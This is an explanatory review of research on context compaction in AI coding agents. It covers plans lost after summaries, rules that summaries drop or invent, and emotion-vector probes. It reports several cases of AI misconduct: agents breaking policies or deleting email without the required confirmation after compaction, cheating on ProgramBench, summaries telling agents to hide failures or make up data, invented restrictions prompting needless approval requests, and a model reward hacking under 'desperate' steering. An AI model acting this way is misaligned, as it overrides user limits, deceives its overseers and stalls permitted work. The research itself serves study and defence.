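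Three fresh instances of Claude Opus scored every run from a packet containing its code and final message. The packets were in random order, with words that might reveal the compactor blacked out. The three instances agreed on every run, but copies of one model could easily share a mistake, so Woolford and Suzuki later gave the same 305 packets to four other models. GPT-6.1 Sol matched the original scores on all 305, GPT-6.1 Terra on 303 and Qwen on 301. GPT-6 Luna matched them on only 237, mainly because its search skipped the hidden folders where most of the extensions were.

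They registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, and wrote the detailed scoring rules before recording any of the study's runs. From pilot runs, they had estimated keep rates of about 0.7 for their own tool and 0.4 for the others. With 35 runs per method, they would detect a gap of that size 80 percent of the time. The main test was a one-sided Boschloo exact test. It assumes that both methods have the same unknown keep rate, computes the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one for each possible value of that rate, and takes the highest probability as the p-value. They tested their tool against pi-vcc first, and went on to the default summary only because that test succeeded. Testing in this order limits the chance of any false positive to 5 percent.

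### How often the agent kept its direction

| Model and method | Runs that kept the direction | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no compaction | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.80–1.00 |
| Qwen, transparent-compact-pi | 24 of 35 | 0.69 | 0.52–0.81 |
| Qwen, the same without guidance | 20 of 35 | 0.57 | 0.41–0.72 |
| Qwen, the same without access to old reasoning | 40 of 70 | 0.57 | 0.45–0.68 |
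| Qwen, default summary | 13 of 35 | 0.37 | 0.23–0.54 |
| Qwen, pi-vcc | 12 of 35 | 0.34 | 0.21–0.51 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, transparent-compact-pi without access to old reasoning | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, default summary | 0 of 20 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.16 |

Without compaction, the agent kept its direction in every run. If it had often changed direction anyway, a low keep rate after compaction would mean little. The runs without compaction needed a longer context window, which meant compressing the model's weights and cache more heavily. That set-up alone doesn't explain the perfect score, because transparent-compact-pi kept the direction in 7 of 10 runs on the same set-up. The median run without compaction read 34.5 million tokens, compared with 15.4 million under transparent-compact-pi and 17.3 million under the default summary.

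Transparent-compact-pi beat pi-vcc by 34 percentage points (p = 0.0028) and the default summary by 31 points (p = 0.0052). It recovered about half of what the other two lost. Nine runs hit the time limit, and the rule for scoring them slightly favoured transparent-compact-pi, but every comparison remained significant under two other defensible scoring rules.

The result is more lopsided for GPT-6.1 Terra, a hosted-only model that took over the session Qwen had begun. All 20 of its default summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation, and 16 included the conclusion that no supported hook existed. Woolford and Suzuki left pi-vcc out of this comparison because of a pilot in which its digest cut the user's request short without marking the cut. In 5 of the 10 pilot runs, Terra stopped to ask the user to finish the message, and the other 5 lost the direction.

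### Two ways for a decision to cross

Woolford and Suzuki propose that a decision can reach the agent after a compaction either as an explicit statement or through its consequences in what the agent later wrote and did. Here the agent stated the decision in its reasoning. The consequences began in the same entry, where the agent told the user it would check how an extension's context is "wired to the TUI instance" and then searched Pi's code for where this happens. A reader can infer from that sentence and those searches alone that the agent wanted the interface object and expected to get it.

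Transparent-compact-pi preserves the searches and the sentence about the wiring. To test whether these were enough, a second version had a recovery tool that could not return old reasoning. With this version, the agent kept the direction in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for the other two compactors combined (p = 0.0061). In 34 of the 40 successful runs, the agent stated the plan before making any recovery call. The agent kept the direction in 75 percent of the runs where it quoted or paraphrased the sentence about the wiring (21 of 28), compared with 45 percent of the rest (19 of 42).

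The registered test shows that transparent-compact-pi's advantage does not depend on access to old reasoning, but it does not establish that the verbatim prose is responsible, because the tested version still had a recovery tool for other material and most of the guidance. The version without guidance provides some evidence that the prose matters. Its tool could reach the old reasoning, but only one answer returned the plan, so most runs had little to rely on except the verbatim record, and 20 of 35 kept the direction. No version removed both features. The most direct test would be to delete the sentence about the wiring from an otherwise identical record, but nobody tried this.

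Woolford and Suzuki's proposal is about text. They use words such as "intention" to describe behaviour, make no claim about what happens inside the model, and did not measure its activations. Their results are consistent with an agent that reads its old words after the compaction and infers the plan from them, much as another reader might. With an open-weight model and a saved session, an experimenter could train a probe to detect whether the model represents the hook as possible, then apply it just before and just after the compaction.

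### Doubts the agent had already settled

In six of the 15 runs without compaction, the agent worried that the hook might be impossible or fragile, or that it would not count as a normal extension. Each time it decided in favour of the hook, usually within an entry or two, because the reasons were still in its context.

After a compaction, the agent had the same doubts again but no longer had the answers to them. Across the five sets of compacted Qwen runs, 101 runs lost the direction. In 65 of them, the agent concluded that an extension could not hook Pi's copy function. In another 17, it thought the hook was too fragile, and in 7 it preferred an approach that was simpler or used only Pi's public functions. Most of the rest ran out of time.

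The agent could arrive at the doubt again more easily than at the answer. Pi's documented interface for extensions has no function for intercepting a copy, so an agent that looks there will naturally suspect that it can't be done. To overcome that suspicion, it has to connect the widget, the interface object and the copy function, which are in different parts of the code. In five of the failed runs under the default summary, the agent learned that Pi passes the interface object to widgets but still maintained that there was no hook.

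Sometimes the agent interpreted the task differently after compaction. In one run under transparent-compact-pi, it rediscovered the hook and called it "the real fix", but built a tool for selecting lines of text and left the hook for later. In a run under the default summary, it found the same approach and rejected it as not a "normal pi extension". Before the compaction, the agent had decided that the user's request allowed this approach.

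### Rereading the code with the plan in mind

Most successful runs rebuilt the plan from Pi's source code. In the comparison of the three compactors, 48 of the 49 runs that kept the direction reread the file that contains the copy path. One of the 22 runs that never reread it kept the direction.

Rereading the file was not enough, because the agent drew opposite conclusions from the same lines. In one run under pi-vcc, it read that Pi sets the copy function when it creates the interface object, and concluded that an extension could not change the function. In another, it read the same code and saw a property that an extension could overwrite. Woolford and Suzuki therefore checked whether the agent had mentioned the hook as an option before it opened the file.

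| Method (Qwen) | Kept, with the plan in mind | Kept, without it |
|---|---|---|
| transparent-compact-pi | 17 of 19 | 6 of 8 |
| The same without guidance | 12 of 13 | 7 of 14 |
| The same without access to old reasoning | 24 of 28 | 12 of 24 |
| pi-vcc | 6 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| Default summary | 6 of 6 | 7 of 20 |
| All runs that reread the file | 65 of 76 (86%) | 38 of 86 (44%) |

The difference has the same direction under every method, so it isn't just a result of pooling good compactors with bad ones. The methods differed more in how often the agent reached the file with the plan in mind, which happened 70 percent of the time under full transparent-compact-pi, 33 percent under pi-vcc and 23 percent under the default summary.

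This analysis was exploratory, and the agents' own behavior determined which group they fell into. An agent that has already named the hook has recovered half of the plan, so it unsurprisingly recovers the rest more often. Longer or more careful runs may also be more likely both to reread the file and to succeed. An experimenter could settle whether naming the hook helps by adding a neutral sentence about it to the new context of randomly chosen runs and leaving it out of the others.

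### Mistaking a summary's claims for one's own findings

All 35 of Qwen's default summaries contained some negative claim about reaching Pi's copy path, and 26 stated outright that it could not be done. The summariser's input left out the reasoning in which the agent solved the problem. What remained was a long investigation with no code at the end, which could plausibly be read as a negative finding.

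In 31 of the 35 runs, the agent acknowledged that it was working from a second-hand account, either by mentioning the compaction or by referring to the summary or its earlier work as something reported to it. In 12 runs, the agent checked one of the summary's claims, almost always one about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. The agents were less cautious about the summary's verdict on the hook. One rejected the hook "as established". Another wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a conclusion that only the summariser had reached. A third named the summary as its source but still adopted the verdict.

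Psychologists would call this a source-monitoring error, in which someone remembers a claim but not its source. Woolford and Suzuki also compare it to choice blindness. In those experiments, people secretly handed the option they had rejected often fail to notice and go on to justify it.

It is uncertain how much damage the error did here. In the Qwen runs, the strength of the summary's claim had no clear relation to whether the agent kept its direction, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen entries. In the Terra runs, negative summaries and lost plans occurred together, but all 20 runs failed, so there were no successful runs for comparison.

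Claude Code provides a simpler example of a summary that presents uncertain material as fact. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases where the harness stopped a command that had run too long, and the summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions, including some on newer models, accepted the result without rerunning the command. The paper's explanation is that the summariser treated terminal output as if the program had saved it.

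*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the wording of a summary changes what an agent does when everything else is held fixed. It takes successful runs on 200 tasks in web research, coding and office work, and stops them a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Twelve different models each shortened the history to about a tenth of its length, and the same agent then continued from each version.

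One research task asked for the name of a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. The last search before compaction turned up Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which fits the merger, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. In the original run, the agent moved on and found the right answer 31 actions later. GLM 5.3 Flash's summary put Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong school after two actions. The summaries by Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol noted the problem with the name. Starting from these, the agent searched for longer and then settled on a different wrong school, although it had already noticed that this one came from a merger of three schools. Only the summaries by Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, which kept several candidates open, led to the right answer. With Claude Opus 5's summary,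 the agent got there by finding a web page that reproduced the question.

All twelve versions also included "gold-rush town" among the clues, though it isn't in the question. The agent had added the phrase to its own searches, and the summarisers treated it as part of the task.

Chen and colleagues had a model label the errors in the summaries behind failed runs, and checked a sample by hand. The summary presented an open hypothesis as settled in 57 percent of the runs that failed before using up their actions, and in 46 percent of those that used them up. The opposite error, dropping or reopening a question that the history had explicitly resolved, appeared in none of the first group and 3.6 percent of the second. The reopened doubt in the Pi session looks like this rarer error, but it is consistent with these figures because the explicit resolution was in reasoning that the summariser never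 received. Agents also reopened a settled question in about 30 percent of the failed runs, so having the resolution in the summary did not always stop them. The labels cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how much each error raises the chance of failure.

A summary can also mislead an agent by leaving out the right option. The *Slipstream* paper, by Chen and colleagues, describes an agent that had partly verified a candidate called Tom but had not checked Declan or Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification. The agent investigated Declan next and never went back to Tom, who was the correct answer. In another example, the agent had finished removing a function from one file and was meant to leave a second file alone. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program.

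### What telling the agent about its compaction changed

In one experiment, Woolford and Suzuki removed nearly all of transparent-compact-pi's guidance on what is missing and how to treat what remains. They did not change the record or what the recovery tool could access.

Agents asked different questions when they had the guidance. With it, they used the recovery tool in 26 of 35 runs and made 37 calls, 8 of them to ask about the design or earlier decisions. Without it, they used the tool in 16 of 35 runs and also made 37 calls, but none were about the design. Most were requests for exact commands or test output.

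When agents asked about the design, six of the eight answers contained the old plan, and five of those six runs kept the direction. In one of those five, the agent first wrongly recalled that an extension could not intercept the copy. It then asked what it had planned, learned of the invisible widget, and finished in 22 minutes, compared with 35 for the median run. In the run that failed despite getting the plan back, the agent asked only after it had reread Pi's code and committed to another approach.

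The keep rate was 24 of 35 with the guidance and 20 of 35 without it, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.18). The 95 percent interval for the effect of the guidance runs from 11 points worse to 32 points better, so the guidance may do nothing or help a good deal. It included both a notice of the gap and a statement that the agent's old reasoning still existed and could be searched. That statement alone may be enough to make an agent start asking about old decisions.

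Agents can notice that information is missing after compaction and still not recover it. Under pi-vcc, one agent wrote that its investigation had been compacted, then guessed what "the conclusion was probably" without searching for it. Another used pi-vcc's tool to retrieve its old searches and file reads, but the tool does not return reasoning. The agent wrote "Now I have the complete context" and built a keyboard shortcut instead of the hook.

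An agent can also see that something is missing from its compacted history without being told. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compared several methods on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, using the model Kimi K2.7 and a window of 16,000 tokens. With its full history, the agent reread files about 10.9 times per task. Methods that deleted tool outputs and left an obvious gap added between 3.8 and 5.0 rereads. Summaries added only 2.35, and the agent also opened slightly fewer new files. The paper interprets this to mean that a visible gap prompts the agent to go back to the source. But a summary might just as well reduce rereading because it already contains what the agent needs, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

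Claude Code's notice warns that the summary may be stale, but Woolford and Suzuki report that it also includes an instruction to carry on "as if the break never happened". They suggest that a strong model may be able to judge how far to trust a summary. In an earlier study by Woolford, transparent-compact-pi's advantage in retaining facts and commitments shrank with the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol.

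### How far one case can be generalised

All the keep rates come from one moment in one session. Woolford and Suzuki chose it because a compaction had already derailed the agent there, so the rates don't measure how often such moments occur. They looked for others and found only a handful of less clear examples. The original derailment also happened under pi-vcc, which may have made the case unusually hard for that tool. Woolford and Suzuki were also testing software that one of them had written. Registration and blind scoring protect the counts against bias fairly well, but not the choice of case or the later AI-assisted reading of the agents' reasoning.

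Alternatives to summaries look less promising in broader tests, since none beat the default summary in the comparison by Salle and colleagues described earlier. But a benchmark score could easily hide what happened in the Pi session, because an agent that abandons its plan and builds a good workaround may still pass.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined a related loss in code repair in *Compact-Bench* (a different work from *CompAct-Bench*). According to Woolford and Suzuki, Sun and Cai's team continued each task from the same state of the code, once with the full history and once with only a summary. Some summaries kept the name of the file to fix and most or all of the code strings that the fix required, but the agent still failed to finish repairs that it completed with the full history. Those summaries had lost the progress of the work, such as which actions the agent had taken and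 which hypotheses it had rejected. A check for surviving facts would also have missed the difference between the compactors in the Pi session, since none of them retained the decision.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of paired restarts in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps and can look up any earlier information again. At 590 boundaries, they restored the same state and let the agent, MiniMax-M3, take up to five actions, either with its recent history intact or with an updated summary and only the latest turn. With the summary, the first action was blocked or produced an error more often, by an average of 0.108 per run. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more of its earlier calls.

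In a separate experiment, Min and colleagues measured how much the agent's choice of next action differed from its choice with the full history. They sampled 24 actions in each condition and computed the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a in the two conditions. After a correction for sampling noise, the distance was 0.149 when the recent history followed an older summary word for word, 0.233 when it was merged into a new summary, and 0.289 when it was missing. Summarising the recent history kept about 40 percent of the benefit of having it in full. This supports the idea that an agent's own recent words and actions influence it in ways that a paraphrase only partly reproduces. Min and colleagues could not determine how much of the loss came from missing information and how much from information that the agent had but did not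 use.

The timing of a compaction also matters, because a decision the agent has already carried out no longer depends on the context alone. In the coding tasks of *CompAct-Bench*, Chen and colleagues found that the average success rate rose from 64 percent when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 86 percent when it came at three quarters. In web research, where nothing is saved to disk, the rate fell from 53 to 35 percent between the same two points. Some of the failures in both settings may be due to the test's rules, which allowed each continued run only as many actions as the original run had left.

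By the three-quarter point, the agent had edited the code in 88 percent of the coding tasks, up from 30 percent at the one-quarter point. It then solved 72 percent of them from the task description and the files alone, with no history or summary. The agent in the Pi session also had the files, but it had not yet written any of the hook into them.

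## What happens to rules, permissions and progress over repeated compactions

An agent that loses a plan during compaction can sometimes reconstruct it from the code. It is much less likely to recover a rule this way, because files show what an agent did, and obeying a prohibition leaves no trace in them.

In ProgramBench tasks, an agent must rebuild a program using its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. The first user message sets three rules against cheating: do not copy the original's source or binary, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. After a compaction, the agent can work out its goal from the documentation and its own half-written code even if the summary is poor, but the rule against using the internet isn't recorded anywhere on the disk.

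In *CompAct-Bench*'s coding tasks, an agent resuming three-quarters of the way through solved most tasks with only the edited files and no history or summary. When Chen and colleagues replaced the edited files with the original code, again without history or summary, it solved only 16 percent. When the agent resumed one-quarter of the way through, adding a summary to the edited files made no real difference (64 percent solved with it, 67 percent without).

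### How often summaries omit rules

Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read the summaries from their ProgramBench runs and mark which of the three rules each one still included. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints "that should persist", but on average the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels and mostly agreed with them. When they disagreed, the model had usually marked a rule as present and the researcher had marked it as missing.

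| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The GPT models compacted much more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so most of the late summaries are theirs. Part of the rise between the first summary and the thirtieth therefore probably reflects which models were still compacting.

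Compaction is more likely to lose instructions about how to work and what to avoid than descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions with a compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions between people and agents, and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand. The next summary omitted 19 percent of them. It omitted 6.2 percent of feature requirements, compared with 35.9 percent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. With a judge model from another company, the overall loss was 24.5 percent and the pattern was similar.

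In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much heavier losses. They wrote 15 "side constraints", instructions that limit how the agent may pursue the user's goal without changing the goal, and inserted each into histories of about 100,000 tokens from chat, tool use and web research. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17 percent of the constraints. Two methods that do not write summaries, one that keeps the last five turns and one that deletes less important words, kept essentially none.

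The test was harder than SWE-chat in some ways, because each rule came in the first message, far from the request for a summary, and was unrelated to the conversation around it. With histories of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90 percent in the tool-use setting. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints already in real GitHub issues, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of those. The summariser may explain more of the gap, since they used mostly open-weight models, while the SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code.

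Asking for the rules in the compaction prompt helps only somewhat. In tool use and research, constraint retention was 14.5 percentage points higher with Pi's format, which has a heading for constraints, than with Anthropic's general prompt. In the chat setting, retention stayed below 40 percent even with an explicit instruction to preserve every user constraint.

### How losses add up

Suppose each compaction keeps a rule with probability 0.9, independently of earlier compactions, and a lost rule is never restored. The rule then survives n compactions with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.81 after two, 0.59 after five and 0.35 after ten. A summariser that looks reliable when tested on one compaction would therefore lose most rules in a session with ten.

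Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, followed 20 project constraints through three rounds of compaction. On average, 46 percent were still correct at the end and 53 percent were gone. The lost constraints included a client's veto on using the database Redis and a deployment region chosen to comply with European privacy law. If the chance of survival were the same in every round, it would be about 77 percent, and only 7.5 percent of constraints would survive ten rounds. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) also tested three rounds, after which 62.0 percent of factual knowledge remained but only 36.3 percent of corrections to procedure.

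Real losses need not be independent, and the ProgramBench figures don't fit the formula. The first summary kept about 69 percent of the rules. If each later summary had independently kept the same share of the remaining rules, the tenth would have been missing an average of 2.9 of the three rules, but it was missing 1.93.

Rules can survive repeated compactions more often than the average retention rate suggests, because summarisers differ. Suppose half of all sessions use a summariser that never loses a rule, and half use one that keeps it with probability 0.8 each time. The average is 0.9 per compaction, but 55 percent of rules survive ten compactions, compared with 35 percent if every summariser kept the rule with probability 0.9. A rule may also be more likely to survive once it is in a summary's list of constraints, because the next summariser can copy the list. Other effects make rules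 less likely to survive. The wording of a rule can weaken with each compaction until the summariser no longer treats it as a rule, and new material leaves less room for it in the summary.

### Whether agents break the rules they lose

A rule missing from a summary leads to a violation only if the rule later becomes relevant and the agent does what it forbids. This seldom happened in ProgramBench. Salle and colleagues examined 60 runs in which the agent had broken no rule before its first compaction. For each summary and each rule, they checked whether the agent broke that rule before the next compaction. The agent broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary omitted it (0.6 percent) and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary stated it (0.3 percent).

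Omitted rules were broken about twice as often as kept ones, but chance could easily produce a difference this small (p = 0.33). In SWE-chat, agents violated 7 of 24 omitted rules that became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (p = 0.28). Neither result establishes that omitting a rule caused more violations. In ProgramBench, compaction can't be the main cause of Claude Opus 4.6's cheating, because 10 of its 12 cheating runs broke a rule before any compaction.

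In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ended every session with a request that the rule forbids, so the test did not depend on chance. (This is a different Chen from those who wrote *CompAct-Bench* and *Slipstream*.) In one scenario, company policy bans email to outside addresses, and the user asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. With the policy in the context, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction to a short summary, they broke the rules in 30 percent of sessions, ranging from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Without any policy, the rate was 47 percent.

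An experiment with GLM-5.1 shows that the missing policy text caused the violations. When Chen gave the model a summary without the policy, it broke the rule in 60 percent of sessions. Restoring the policy to the same summary brought the rate back to zero.

GLM-5.1's good record depended on its own summaries. It broke the rules in 7 percent of sessions with them, but in 53 percent with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93 percent with its own summaries to 13 percent with GLM-5.1's.

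Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Models often refuse to break safety norms even without a stated rule because training has put those norms in the weights, whereas a company's spending limit exists only in the context. The violation rate rose to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction.

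Wang and colleagues also tested a less direct prompt to break a rule, based on an incident that Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described in February 2026. An OpenClaw agent had deleted her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted email in 30 of them in response to a message such as "continue".

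The summary left out the instruction in 75 of 100 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those 75 (37 percent), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8 percent). Repeating the instruction after compaction, with the same summary and inbox, reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some summaries also changed the task, which may be why the number didn't fall further. For example, one described the job as deleting promotional mail and spam.

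Agents can also stop following rules that are still in their context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this without compaction. Early in a debugging session, the agent read a policy file with three formatting requirements and five prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5 but only 33 percent at turn 16. It included a required incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly all the rules throughout.

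Gamage attributes the decline to attention spreading over a longer context. Another possible reason is that each response with the incident number gives the model one more example to follow, while obeying a prohibition adds no example. An operator who checks only for the required text would miss violations of the prohibitions. Repeating the rules restored compliance, so a compaction that keeps a prohibition could strengthen it by placing it in a shorter context. Gamage tested only formatting rules, and prohibitions with real consequences may be followed more reliably.

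### Rules and permissions that summaries change or invent

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how binding rules weaken when one agent hands work to another. In its examples, a missing authorisation became an optional check, and an expired exception became a precedent for continuing. Repeated compression disabled the rule in 97.2 percent of cases, and the receiving agent took the forbidden action in 31.9 percent. A change called "ownership deferral" disabled the rule less often (76.7 percent) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8 percent), so the danger depends partly on what replaces the rule in the handoff.

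Summaries can also contain rules and permissions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) used simulated office and coding tasks with a ledger of which actions were allowed and which needed approval. In one set of 2,138 summaries, Qwen3-8B added unsupported restrictions in 1.2 percent and unsupported permissions in 0.1 percent. The rates for gpt-oss-20b were 2.4 and 1.3 percent. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed these cases, but they read only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

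False permissions were rarer but more dangerous. In one task, a person approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. In the summary, this became approval on condition that a maintenance window was open. Chu tested such sentences by restarting the agent from the same point, with the false sentence either left in or replaced by neutral filler. Across two sets of restarts, replacing the sentence cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. The agent took none when it had the full history. However, Chu combined the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48, which could be due to chance.

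False restrictions made agents ask for approval they didn't need, and removing the sentence that stated the restriction usually didn't stop the requests. In the main test, agents asked for approval in 126 of 148 runs with the sentence and 119 of 148 without it (p = 0.58). A follow-up found a larger effect (p = 0.027), though it came mostly from one model. Another test again found no significant effect.

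The agents often seemed to be missing a different fact, the name of the target they were allowed to use. In one task, the agent was free to publish to a page called "release-notes", but it had asked to publish to "release notes for version 4.2" and the system had refused. The summary misreported this refusal as a general requirement for approval. With that sentence removed, the agent still didn't know the right name. In the main test, stating the true permission, including the allowed target, reduced the number of runs with requests to 43 of 148.

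Many invented restrictions began before the agent wrote the summary. In 46 of 64 cases from the tasks Chu used for development, the agent had already guessed in its reasoning that an action might need approval. The system prompt contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On a separate set of tasks, this cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 percent. The agents still requested approval about as often when they needed it.

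Chu also cites two reports from OpenAI on summaries written during reinforcement learning. In one case, an agent followed task restrictions it had invented before the compaction. Other summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's.

### Lost progress and flat benchmark scores

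Agents can lose a lot of progress in a single compaction. In *CompAct-Bench*, the agent had solved every task in all three attempts with its full history. After compaction, it completed an average of 56.7 percent of them across twelve summarisers, ranging from 46.0 percent with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5 percent with summaries by Claude Opus 5. The agent always received the original task description word for word, so these failures mostly reflect lost progress rather than lost rules. Among failed runs, those whose summary omitted something critical were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work.

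These results seem to conflict with the comparison by Salle and colleagues, in which compacting earlier, and therefore more often, hardly changed the scores of the two models with million-token windows. The difference may be that *CompAct-Bench* gives the agent little chance to recover information missing from a summary. It limits further actions, so an agent that spends ten steps rediscovering something may run out. The summaries can also be very short, around 230 tokens for coding tasks compacted early. In the benchmarks Salle and colleagues used, agents had six to ten hours and could reread their files. The web research tasks in *CompAct-Bench* leave no files to reread, and the agent completed 62 percent of these tasks with Claude Opus 5's summaries, compared with 81 percent of the coding tasks.

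GPT-5.3-Codex was an exception to the flat scores. It did worse on PaperBench at low thresholds, and it also lost accuracy in runs with about eight or more compactions. By sixteen compactions, its score was roughly 0.10 below the average for the same task, while GPT-5.4 showed no such decline. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries or reorient themselves more easily after a compaction.

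A flat score can also hide broken rules, because most benchmarks grade only the finished product. Salle and colleagues rescored their ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however often the agent compacted. The new scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.14 below with four to seven compactions and 0.28 below with 32 or more. This doesn't show that compaction caused the decline, because longer runs have more compactions and more time for cheating, and no group had more than three violations per model.

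### Pinning rules outside the summary

A harness can pin a rule by storing it outside the summary and inserting it word for word after every compaction, so the summariser doesn't have to keep it each time. If the harness captures the rule with probability 0.9 and always reinserts it, the rule still has a 0.9 chance of being present after ten compactions, compared with 0.35 in the earlier example.

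In Chen's tests, pinning a policy took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in all seven models. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious, since they completed 99 percent of permitted actions with the pinned policy, compared with 90 percent when the policy was in the ordinary context. Putting the policy in a system prompt that the harness never compacts has the same effect, as does Claude Code's reloading of CLAUDE.md. Compaction caused no extra violations when Chen put the policy in the system prompt, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the policy was a user instruction and by 33 when it came from a tool.

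The harness first has to identify the rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and copy any constraints into a separate list, which the harness added to the summary. The list included 90 to 95 percent of them. On questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule, compliance rose from about 54 percent to 93 to 96 percent. Because the small model reads only user messages, it would miss rules in a policy file like the one Gamage used.

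Pinned rules also need a reliable way to change. When Chen added a message that falsely claimed an operator's authority to cancel the pinned policy, agents broke the policy in 17 percent of sessions. Labelling the policy as one the conversation could not override reduced the rate to 10 percent.

An agent may also follow a false sentence in the summary despite a correct pinned entry. When Chu planted a false approval in summaries, agents took the unauthorised action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions after the summary reduced this only to 42 runs, while replacing the false sentence with neutral filler reduced it to 1.

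## Whether emotion-like states reset

A harness can preserve a rule through compaction by copying its text into the new context, but it can't copy a state that exists only in the model's activations. If an agent represented something like desperation just before compaction, it will do so just afterwards only if the new context evokes that representation again.

Most of the evidence about such states comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and influence what the model does. They use the term "functional emotions" to mean that the model behaves as a person with the emotion might, and that its internal representation of the emotion helps cause the behaviour. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they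 did not study compaction.

### How Anthropic extracted emotion vectors

The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which a character experiences that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. This produced about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers ran the stories through the model, recorded its residual stream activations, and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.

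For an emotion e, let āₑ be the average activation over its 1,200 stories, and ā the average over all the emotions. The first version of the emotion vector is

vₑ = āₑ − ā.

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. To remove other variation that has nothing to do with emotion, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model. They found the directions u₁, u₂, … along which those activations vary most, taking enough of them to account for half of the variance, and subtracted the part of vₑ that lies along them:

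vₑ′ = vₑ − Σⱼ (vₑ · uⱼ) uⱼ.

The finished vector works as a probe. The further a token's activation extends in the direction of vₑ′, the more strongly the model represents the corresponding emotion at that token. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The readings depend on meaning as well as emotional words. In one test, a user says they took some Tylenol, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose rises towards a life-threatening amount, the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls.

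Steering shows that the vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each of 64 activities an Elo score, a chess rating that turns wins and losses into one number. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose an activity over a formerly equal one about 77 percent of the time after a 212-point rise and about 15 percent of the time after a 303-point drop.

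### Desperation in a coding task

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a coding session in which Claude had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. The reading for "desperate" was low at first, rose after each failure, and spiked when Claude considered cheating. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, although the shortcut would not work for other lists. When the shortcut passed the tests, the reading fell.

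Passing tests without solving the task is called reward hacking. To find out whether the representation of desperation contributed to it, the researchers steered the model on similar tasks. Adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

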